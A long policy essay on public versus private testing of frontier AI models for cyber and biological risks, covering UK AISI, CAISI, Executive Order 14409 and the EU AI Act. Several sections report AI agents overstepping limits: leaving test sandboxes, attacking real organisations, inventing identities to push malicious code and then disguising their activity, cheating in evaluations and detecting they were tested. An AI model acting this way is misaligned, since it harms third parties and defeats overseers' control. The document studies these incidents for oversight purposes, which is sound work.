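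Both sets of results can be right. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to respect restrictions, then tested it on a situation modelled on that attack. UK AISI used a different situation, and the training may not have carried over. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's documentation that its alignment results are limited, in part by the model's awareness that it is being tested.

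The disagreement is good evidence for having a second tester that designs its own tests. It is weaker evidence that this tester must be a public body, because nothing in the published account of UK AISI's test depends on secret information. A private group could have built the same simulation if OpenAI had given it the same version of the model and let it publish an embarrassing result.

### What OpenAI and Irregular found

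GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence came mainly from attacks on software products. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISSI used the same test on Kimi K3. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra had seen the flaws during training, so it built a version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In later tests guided by experts, it found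 working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

None of that evidence involves an industrial control system. OpenAI does consider such systems, since its lower "High" level covers models that can meaningfully help with "enterprise or industrial intrusion operations", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. But testing models on the worst browser flaws will mostly show the company how well they can attack browsers.

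Irregular also compared the two models on its FrontierCyber test, which uses 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The table gives success rates on that test and two others.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
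| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The last row, evasion, is important for infrastructure. It means getting past defences without detection, which UK AISI's ranges barely measure because nobody is monitoring them. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between the two models. If that holds more generally, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy to GPT-6 Astra's perfect record may overstate how much more dangerous the newer model is to an operator with a good security team.

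Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI, however, reports attacks on a "hardened" browser and operating system, and UK AISI calls Zero Energy a "hardened" network. These accounts seem to conflict, probably because the three organisations use the word for different things. Irregular's most difficult challenges are real products, whereas Zero Energy is a carefully configured network with some of its protections missing. An operator who read all three reports would struggle to tell whether its own network counted as hardened. A public body could usefully set a common definition without needing secret information.

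The evaluators agree on the main point, that GPT-6 Astra is much better at attacking computer systems than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, UK AISI considers the Zero Energy results to support OpenAI's Critical rating. This agreement is somewhat less reassuring because the evaluators are not entirely separate. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation and also helps build UK AISI's exercises, so UK AISI's tests could miss the same things that Irregular's methods miss.

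### What government adds

UK AISI runs the same cyber ranges on competing companies' models, which makes exaggerated claims easier to spot. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating. UK AISI's results showed that the model's cyber capabilities were real and that GPT-5.5 was close behind. A private evaluator can make the same comparison only if rival developers all give it access.

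Government staff have also found flaws that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the American centre with discovering two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. The centre's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent to create an attack that worked about half the time.

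The argument that governments can design better tests because they have secret knowledge is harder to assess. UK AISI says its partnerships with the NCSC, the government's defence laboratory and the national security community give it "deep insight into existing threats". Such insight could change a test's design. For example, American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. A range that rewards a model for taking over a network as fast as possible is a poor test of whether the model could help a group like that, which mainly wants to stay hidden. But the agencies published that information, so a private evaluator could use it too. The published account of Zero Energy also gives no sign that its design drew on anything secret.

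Government's clearest advantage comes after a test, when it can advise organisations on how to respond. The NCSC published its advice with the Zero Energy results. Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours. He also warned that freely downloadable models would probably match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. An attacker could then run such a model without OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring, which would remove one of the main reasons to discount tests on models without safeguards.

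Irregular can publish its results and report flaws to vendors, but a water company has little reason to change its plans on a start-up's advice. The NCSC already advises such companies, and ministers can reinforce its message, as they did in the UK government's *Open letter to business leaders*. Government can also link a test result to an actual intrusion at one operator and warn the others.

The NCSC can warn a water company but cannot order it to act, although British regulators have had some power over the security of essential services since 2018. The ministers' letter refers to a bill that would strengthen those protections. The American agency CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies but not to private power companies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States had completed a voluntary framework for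 testing models' hacking abilities by August 2026. The NSA's part of the framework is a classified benchmark, which will limit how much any warning can explain.

### Equipment and skills outside government

UK AISI needed SpecterOps to help it imitate an office network, the kind of network most security specialists know best. It would probably need more help to imitate a power station. Manufacturers know how their controllers fail, and operators know how their plant is wired and what happens downstream when a valve closes. A government can buy the same controller, but it would still need the plant's engineers to tell it whether an attack would cause a blackout or only a minor disruption.

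Some governments have equipment for testing attacks on infrastructure. In 2007, Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Energy Department, wrecked a large diesel generator by remote command to show that a cyber attack could do physical damage. The laboratory also has its own power grid for experiments. This is a strength for the American government, though the equipment and the people who understand it are not at CAISI. A university in Singapore runs a small working water-treatment plant for security research, so an evaluator doesn't have to be a public body or a utility to test on real machinery.

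The British government has used frontier models on real software rather than in a simulation. Its *When AI leaves the lab* describes how it gave its teams access to the models and let them build tools to look for weaknesses in government code. It needed no outside permission because it owned the code. Most British power and water companies are private, so a similar exercise on their control systems would need their consent.

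Tests on real equipment would also be slow. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI. The 12 runs had a median of more than 15 hours, so they could fit into four days only if several copies of the range ran at once. A laboratory with a single physical model of a waterworks would have to do them one at a time and repair anything that broke. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, 12 runs would take about three weeks, which is most of the 30 days of early access that the American government can ask for under Executive Order 14409. Physical tests might make more sense for a few models a year, after a simulation has shown that they can get through the office network.

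Evaluators would also have to keep the equipment completely separate from any working plant, since agents have escaped from cyber tests before, including a test run by UK AISI. They would need products from manufacturers, who have mixed motives for lending them. A manufacturer that lends a controller may learn about a serious flaw before any attacker does, but it may also have to tell hundreds of customers to replace their controllers. Some manufacturers will want a say over publication in return for their help, much as AI developers do.

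## Whether public bodies can run the tests well

Governments lack knowledge of AI models as well as of power stations. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the government is "playing catch-up". Egan and colleagues think companies lack both the national-security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks, so the government should pay to acquire the technical skill. Critics of public testing see the government's lack of expertise as a reason to leave the work to private engineers.

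Whether a public body can run these tests well depends on how many people the work takes, what they cost, what developers let them see, and whether they can keep a dangerous test under control.

### How many people the work takes

Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff a public body would need by counting the people who do similar work for other American regulators. They found about 40 for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, 1,200 for medical devices and 1,800 for aviation. They divided each number by the revenue of the matching industry and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative-AI industry in 2024. They concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US or the EU could need hundreds of auditors.

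AI revenue has grown several times over since then. In August 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and in September Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The figures are unaudited and extrapolate from a recent period to a full year. The last column of the table applies the 2024 ratios to the two companies' combined $135 billion.

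| Industry | Public auditing staff | Staff per $1bn of revenue | Scaled to a $25bn AI industry | Scaled to $135bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 | about 9,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 28.92 | 600–900 | about 3,900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 6.54 | 100–200 | about 880 |

The staff requirement rises more than fivefold, but the amount of testing work does not. A developer that sells one model to five times as many customers still has only one model to test. Stein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that demand for audits does not necessarily grow with an industry's size.

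The ratios are also fragile. For aviation, Stein and colleagues divided by about $63 billion of revenue from commercial aircraft. For nuclear cybersecurity, they divided by only about $540 million, an estimate based on sales of security products to the energy sector. Using the plants' electricity sales instead, perhaps $30 billion a year, would have given about 30 people for a $25 billion AI industry. The nuclear staff count also combines three programmes of 12 people each, only one of which concerns cybersecurity. The others cover workers' fitness for duty, including drug testing, and mock armed attacks on plants.

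The results for the power grid look equally odd. Fewer than 30 public staff oversee the grid's cybersecurity, mostly by setting standards, yet the method scales that number up to between 250 and 400. That estimate is higher than the one for medical devices, which officials examine directly.

Stein and colleagues made a second, more useful estimate that starts from the tests. For one new model, if the risks remain high, they estimate that expert red-teaming, tests that give the model extra software tools, and experiments on how people use it would each take 10 to 100 people for a month. Judging the evidence would take another 3 to 20 people for a month, and managing the project would take 2 to 5. The total is 35 to 325 person-months.

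A public body that tested one new model a month would therefore need between 35 and 325 full-time staff, regardless of how much the developers earned. The likely range is narrower, because the separate tasks would rarely all need the most or the fewest staff at once. Several models may arrive in the same month, so Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts the body can call on quickly.

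UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story. That falls within the range, but not all of them work on pathogens and hacking, because the institute also studies how chatbots influence voters and whether AI makes office workers more productive. "Hundreds" is therefore a reasonable guess for the staff a body needs to test every important model in depth, but a smaller body can do useful work if it chooses its models carefully.

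### Money, pay and turnover

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That would put UK AISI's annual budget at around $80 million. The Indian Express reports £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding for UK AISI, which must be a total for several years.

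Stein and colleagues found an average salary of $182,000 for deep-learning engineers. At that salary, CAISSI's whole allocation would pay for about 55 engineers, with nothing left for pensions, computers or laboratories. A biological trial would be especially hard to afford. The Active Site trial took 22,600 paid hours, which at an assumed $25 an hour would cost $565,000 in wages alone, more than a twentieth of CAISSI's annual funding.

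Cyber tests are cheaper to run once somebody has built them. A dozen runs on UK AISI's Zero Energy range cost roughly $2,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and most of the expense was in the five months spent building the range.

Still, a public body that cuts its test runs short to save money may report that a model can't do something when the model only needed more computing. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changed both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve.

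Pay is a harder problem for governments than computing. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers packages of up to about £145,000. That is generous for the British civil service but far less than leading AI companies pay, especially counting shares. The institute still attracts people who could earn more elsewhere. Xander Davies, who leads one of its red teams, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Early access to unreleased models and a sense of public duty probably help it recruit, though they may do less to keep people with families and mortgages.

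Money does not fix leadership turnover. In April 2026 the US government hired a director for CAISSI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's staff also now report informally to a White House office.

This instability hasn't stopped the technical work, since DualChem and the draft guide to uplift studies both came out that autumn. But losing directors would probably do damage slowly, as people decline to join and those who stay are afraid to plan test programmes three years ahead. Private evaluators face similar instability, since they can lose a major donor or client.

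### What developers let testers see

A skilled, well-funded tester also needs time with the model. The American government can ask for up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409. UK AISI often works faster. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it was the only government body outside the United States with access.

Its test of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model to the public only days later, judging by the dates in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The public learned the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. On that schedule, a developer gets some warning before it releases a model but little time to fix a serious problem, and everyone else gets no warning before the release.

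Private testers get about as much time as public bodies do. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025. The developer usually sets the period in both sectors. A few weeks is enough for question sets and cyber ranges but far too short for a laboratory trial with beginners.

Public bodies seem to have a modest advantage in the kind of access they get. UK AISI can switch off the filters that block cyber attacks because developers treat it as a trusted partner. AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI have also given it non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. This matters because a tester with limited access may miss a dangerous capability, or report a danger that the developer's other safeguards would have stopped.

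But developers can give private testers the same access. The Active Site trial used models without their safety classifiers, and OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's normally hidden reasoning. The British institute has no legal right to its access either, so what each tester gets depends mostly on how much developers trust it.

A government tester's access can also depend on another government. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. British officials then negotiated with the White House to keep their access. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces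 Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the block as covering all testing bodies outside the United States. A block that broad could also shut out private firms such as Israel's Irregular.

For most countries, the most serious limit on public testing may be that the government can't make a foreign company hand over an unreleased model. A lack of good engineers is easier to fix, because a government can hire them in a year or two.

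### UK AISI's accident in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations on the open internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to generalise because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

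In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

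The agents didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet, because UK AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went too far in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

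UK AISI had reasons to expect trouble. In April it had described an agent that worked out the institute's name and identified one of its operators from inside a sealed test environment. On 21 July, four days before the unauthorised actions began, it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The institute admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit this quickly enough. It therefore had much of the relevant expertise but had not yet applied it to its own test.

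Within an hour of the alarm, staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. But the agents had been active since 25 July, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself. General security monitoring detected them. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after this and similar incidents that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

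UK AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also planned to have METR, a private non-profit, independently review the incident. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work remaining.

The accident is relevant to the argument from secrecy because supporters of public testing expect a government body to be better than a private one at keeping hazardous material inside the building. In this case, the first sign of trouble was data leaving the building. The test concerned hacking, but an agent with the same open connection in a biological test could have sent out dangerous questions or answers.

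### Similar failures at private testers

Tests run by private companies also went wrong in 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Irregular had supplied the test environment, which should have had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left one open. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think the real systems were part of the exercise.

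The three Claude models behaved differently when they saw signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noticed too, but then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked.

Irregular also ran a test for OpenAI in which a target's invented name happened to match that of a real website, and the model attacked the site. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single fault in one test scenario. Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a test environment. According to TechRadar, Irregular was evaluating the agents in several of the year's incidents.

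OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face another way, by escaping from OpenAI's own closed environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents in that attack and others.

Agents went out of bounds in 8.2 per cent of UK AISI's runs (10 of 122) and caused incidents in about 0.002 per cent of Anthropic's (3 of 141,006). The first rate is almost 4,000 times the second, but the two are not directly comparable. UK AISI's figure comes from one difficult challenge with the internet open in every run, while Anthropic's covers a large collection of tests, most of which presumably had no working internet connection. A fair comparison would count only runs in which an agent could reach the internet,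 and use the same models and the same definition of an incident.

The public body did slightly better at detection. UK AISI's own staff caught the agents within three days and told the public a week later. Anthropic found its cases in a retrospective review, and two of the affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing before then. But UK AISI was partly lucky that the agent used Tor, and an agent that drew less attention might have continued for longer.

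One public body and a few companies are too few to show which sector runs safer tests, but the causes of their mistakes show where to look for improvements. UK AISI took a risk that had become too large, Irregular set up an environment wrongly, and OpenAI relied on a barrier with an unknown flaw. Any of the three could have made any of these mistakes. Someone checking Irregular's connection before the test might have closed it, but a government licence or security clearance would not have.

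Irregular's single fault affected several customers because they all relied on the same supplier. If a government made one public institute the only tester for dangerous capabilities, a mistake in the institute's set-up could likewise spoil every developer's results at once. SC Media's commentary recommends that testing contracts give customers the right to learn later whether their runs used a faulty configuration. A public body should keep records that would show this, even though it has no paying customer to insist on seeing them.

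### Learning by testing

A public body that starts with little skill can improve by running evaluations itself, which is partly why Stein and colleagues recommend that AI institutes do so. They also warn that the private firms that learn most from their access have little incentive to share that knowledge, and give the example of oil companies' research on climate change.

UK AISI is the best evidence that a public body can run these tests well. In June 2023 the British department that now houses it employed one AI researcher. UK AISI says it had more than 30 technical researchers less than a year later, and that by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. It has also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other testers can use for free.

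The results of particular tests are better evidence of skill than the number of models tested, which measures activity. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and companies use such findings to fix their products. UK AISI's simulation of out-of-scope attacks also detected behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

UK AISI acquired much of this skill by hiring research leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and other staff from technology companies and the intelligence agencies. Its record is therefore at least as strong evidence that a government can attract experts as that testing creates them. The institute still buys help from SpecterOps and Irregular, and it missed the misconfigured router in Zero Energy.

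CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with far less money than UK AISI, so a small budget does not prevent a public body from testing. It probably limits how deeply the centre can examine each model and how many new tests it can build. The objection about expertise is therefore much stronger against a poorly funded institute with no permanent director than against public testing in general.

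UK AISI has also started work on AI models that learn from biological data, which private evaluators had largely neglected. In October 2026 it reported that leaving hazardous data out of a protein model's training is an effective safeguard, but that further training by users may undo it. It also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, a university that restricts access to its tool gains little protection once the paper describing it is public.

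## Who decides what the results mean

Someone has to decide how worrying a test result is. GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's simulated company network, Zero Energy, in all 12 runs, but a minister could not tell from that score alone whether the model threatened British hospitals.

### The assumptions behind a risk finding

To turn a score into a finding about risk, someone has to make assumptions about who would use the model and what defences they would meet, and decide how much harm is acceptable. In a hypothetical case, tests suggest that a model would raise an attacker's chance of breaking into a water company's control system from 2 to 6 per cent per serious attempt. The model would then cause 0.4 extra break-ins a year if there were 10 serious attempts, and four if there were 100. If water companies improved their defences enough to halve the chance of a break-in both with and without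 the model, the number of extra break-ins would also halve. Officials would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining harm from a model that also helps those companies find and fix their own flaws.

The rise from 2 to 6 per cent is a technical estimate. Engineers can argue about how closely the simulated network resembles a real one, and more tests can settle some of that argument. The effect of better defences is also mostly a technical question, though the water companies hold many of the facts. Estimating the number of attempts requires intelligence about which groups want to attack, which of them already have the skills, and which could get hold of the model. How much harm to accept is a political question, because it involves weighing harm to some people against benefits to others, which no experiment can settle.

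In practice these judgements get mixed together. An analyst who can't choose between 4 and 8 per cent may report 8 to be safe, which builds a view about acceptable harm into a technical figure. Setting a threshold builds in such a view on a larger scale. A low threshold delays harmless models and a high one misses dangerous ones, so whoever sets it has to decide which mistake is worse. In biology, developers such as Anthropic currently make that choice.

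### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The American government has given an intelligence agency the job of deciding what the results of cyber evaluations mean. On 2 June 2026, section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. They had to consult NIST's director, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

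The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. There is a good reason for the secrecy. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect.

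The NSA's director then makes a determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. This could mean choosing the threshold or deciding whether a particular model passes it, because the sentence about "such a determination" directly follows the clause on setting the threshold. Ropes & Gray and Hickok read it as covering decisions on particular models, while Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, reads it as covering both.

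Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a previous draft allowed 90 days and an early draft would have made the process mandatory.

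The last part of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The NSA therefore decides whether a model is capable enough for special handling, but does not approve its release. The order does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly. Formally, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

This leaves several ways for a dangerous model to get through. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

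### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary framework was finished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework, unlike the benchmark and threshold, is not classified, but that the White House has no plan to publish it. Axios also reports that the framework expressly does not restrict open models after their release.

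The White House framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to UK AISI because British officials had to negotiate with the White House in September to keep the institute's access.

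Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The lawsuit seems more likely to reveal the framework than the threshold, because the government cannot withhold the framework simply by citing its classification. For now, outsiders can't tell which models, if any, the NSA has designated since August.

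There is better evidence of how the government treated worrying models before the framework existed. The Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (quoted in RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared a wider launch in early July.

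Critics with different politics say this is effectively licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order had set up an involuntary preapproval system from the start.

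The events of June are good evidence that a developer may find it hard to refuse a government request. They are weaker evidence about the framework, because it was unfinished and export controls rest on separate legal powers. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. Such a ruling would help a company willing to sue, but not one that would rather stay in the government's "good graces", as a source put it to Axios.

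### No equivalent for pathogens

Section 3 covers cyber capability but does not mention pathogens. A model that could help someone engineer a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and nothing in the order would prompt its developer to offer it for review. CAISI can still test such a model under its voluntary agreements, but no published American rule makes a public body responsible for deciding when the results are alarming.

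Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to monitor their models for biological, chemical and cyber threats during training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An internal team, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board are supposed to check that the controls work. Everyone who judges the results therefore works for the company, sits on its board or depends on it for payment. Reuters reports that the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027.

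Public judgement of biological risks may eventually come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's areas of interest include biosecurity, energy and the water supply. The group's charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches. At its first meeting, the group commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study three subjects, including biosecurity, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState.

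A biological version of section 3 would also need something to measure. A cyber benchmark can count working attacks, and a model may produce dozens in a week. The Active Site laboratory trial took eight weeks and produced only nine successes. A biological threshold would therefore depend more on expert opinion, so it would matter more who the experts are and whom they work for.

### European and British powers

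The European Commission has the legal powers that the American order avoids. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is public, and a developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross it. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, so the threshold can catch a harmless model and miss a dangerous one trained with less computing. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

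Developers of these models must test them and reduce the systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons and cyber attacks. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is not enough to check compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from an independent scientific panel. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

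These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026. Developers still don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and they can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

UK AISI is not a regulator and has no power over releases. It reports its findings to the developer and often to the public. The developer then decides what to do, and the NCSC may advise companies on how to protect themselves. This arrangement may help UK AISI get access, since a developer that cooperates risks embarrassment but not a ban. It also means a developer can ignore a finding.

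| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | NSA's director, for cyber | European Commission | UK AISI reports, developers decide |
| Threshold | Classified, based on cyber capability | Public, based mainly on training computation | None in law |
| Pathogens | Outside section 3 | Covered | Tested |
| Power over release | None under section 3, though export controls exist | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |

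### The case for public judgement

Developers have a stake in how their results are interpreted. OpenAI wrote the definition of its Critical level for cybersecurity, decided that GPT-6 Astra met it, and set the terms for selling the model. To its credit, it reached an inconvenient conclusion, but the public had to rely on it to do so. A company that expected a rival to release a similar model the next week would have strong reasons to interpret the same evidence more generously.

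A public body has no AI product to sell, and it can combine test results with intelligence about attackers. For example, it may know that a group that had no interest in water systems last year has started studying them. A developer could easily miss that, and a private evaluator might have no lawful way to find out.

The best argument for having governments judge the results is that whoever decides how much harm is acceptable should answer to the people who could be harmed. People whose water supply is at risk can vote out a government, and their representatives can question the officials who made the decision, but they have no vote on OpenAI's board. Better engineering cannot replace this accountability, because engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

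This argument works only if people can find out what the government decided. Hickok points out that the executive order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. She compares it unfavourably with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that outsiders can eventually examine. Congress's intelligence committees already oversee the NSA and can question its director in private, but voters can't judge a decision that their representatives aren't allowed to discuss in public. Accountability is therefore a much better argument for the European arrangement than for a classified American one.

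### Liu's objection and the NSA's own interests

In the Federation of American Scientists' paper, Liu objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. If the benchmark gave too much weight to attacks on browsers and too little to attacks on industrial controllers, it could miss a model that was unusually dangerous to a power grid. The officials who chose those weights would then review the result and might see nothing wrong.

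The order's consultation requirement partly addresses the problem. The National Cyber Director or the head of CISA might notice it, but neither has a veto, and both serve the same president as the NSA's director.

Combining the two jobs is also common. The FAA writes aircraft safety standards and decides whether an aircraft meets them, and the European Commission both interprets and enforces the AI Act. But manufacturers can read the FAA's standards and challenge its decisions in court. Under section 3, by contrast, the standard is secret, and the order's usual disclaimer means it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Liu would add outside assessors from federally funded research centres and leave the final decision with the agencies.

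The NSA's other work creates a conflict of interest too. It breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it can use a model that is good at finding unknown flaws. Its director has traditionally also led US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president's June 2026 national-security memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Harris and Cho write that defence and security agencies have reportedly already used Anthropic's models in cyber operations.

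It is hard to predict how this interest would affect the NSA's decisions. The agency might set the threshold low, because each designation could give it up to 30 days with a model that almost nobody else has. Or it might be slow to tell a software company about a flaw a model had found, because a fix would close a route into a foreign network. No public evidence shows that it has done either. The NSA also protects American government networks, which gives it a reason to take dangerous models seriously. In addition, the government has a process in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose the flaws they find.

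Under the order, the access terms may also limit how the government uses a model. Such terms could stop the NSA from using a submitted model for spying, but outsiders can't check whether they do while the framework is unpublished.

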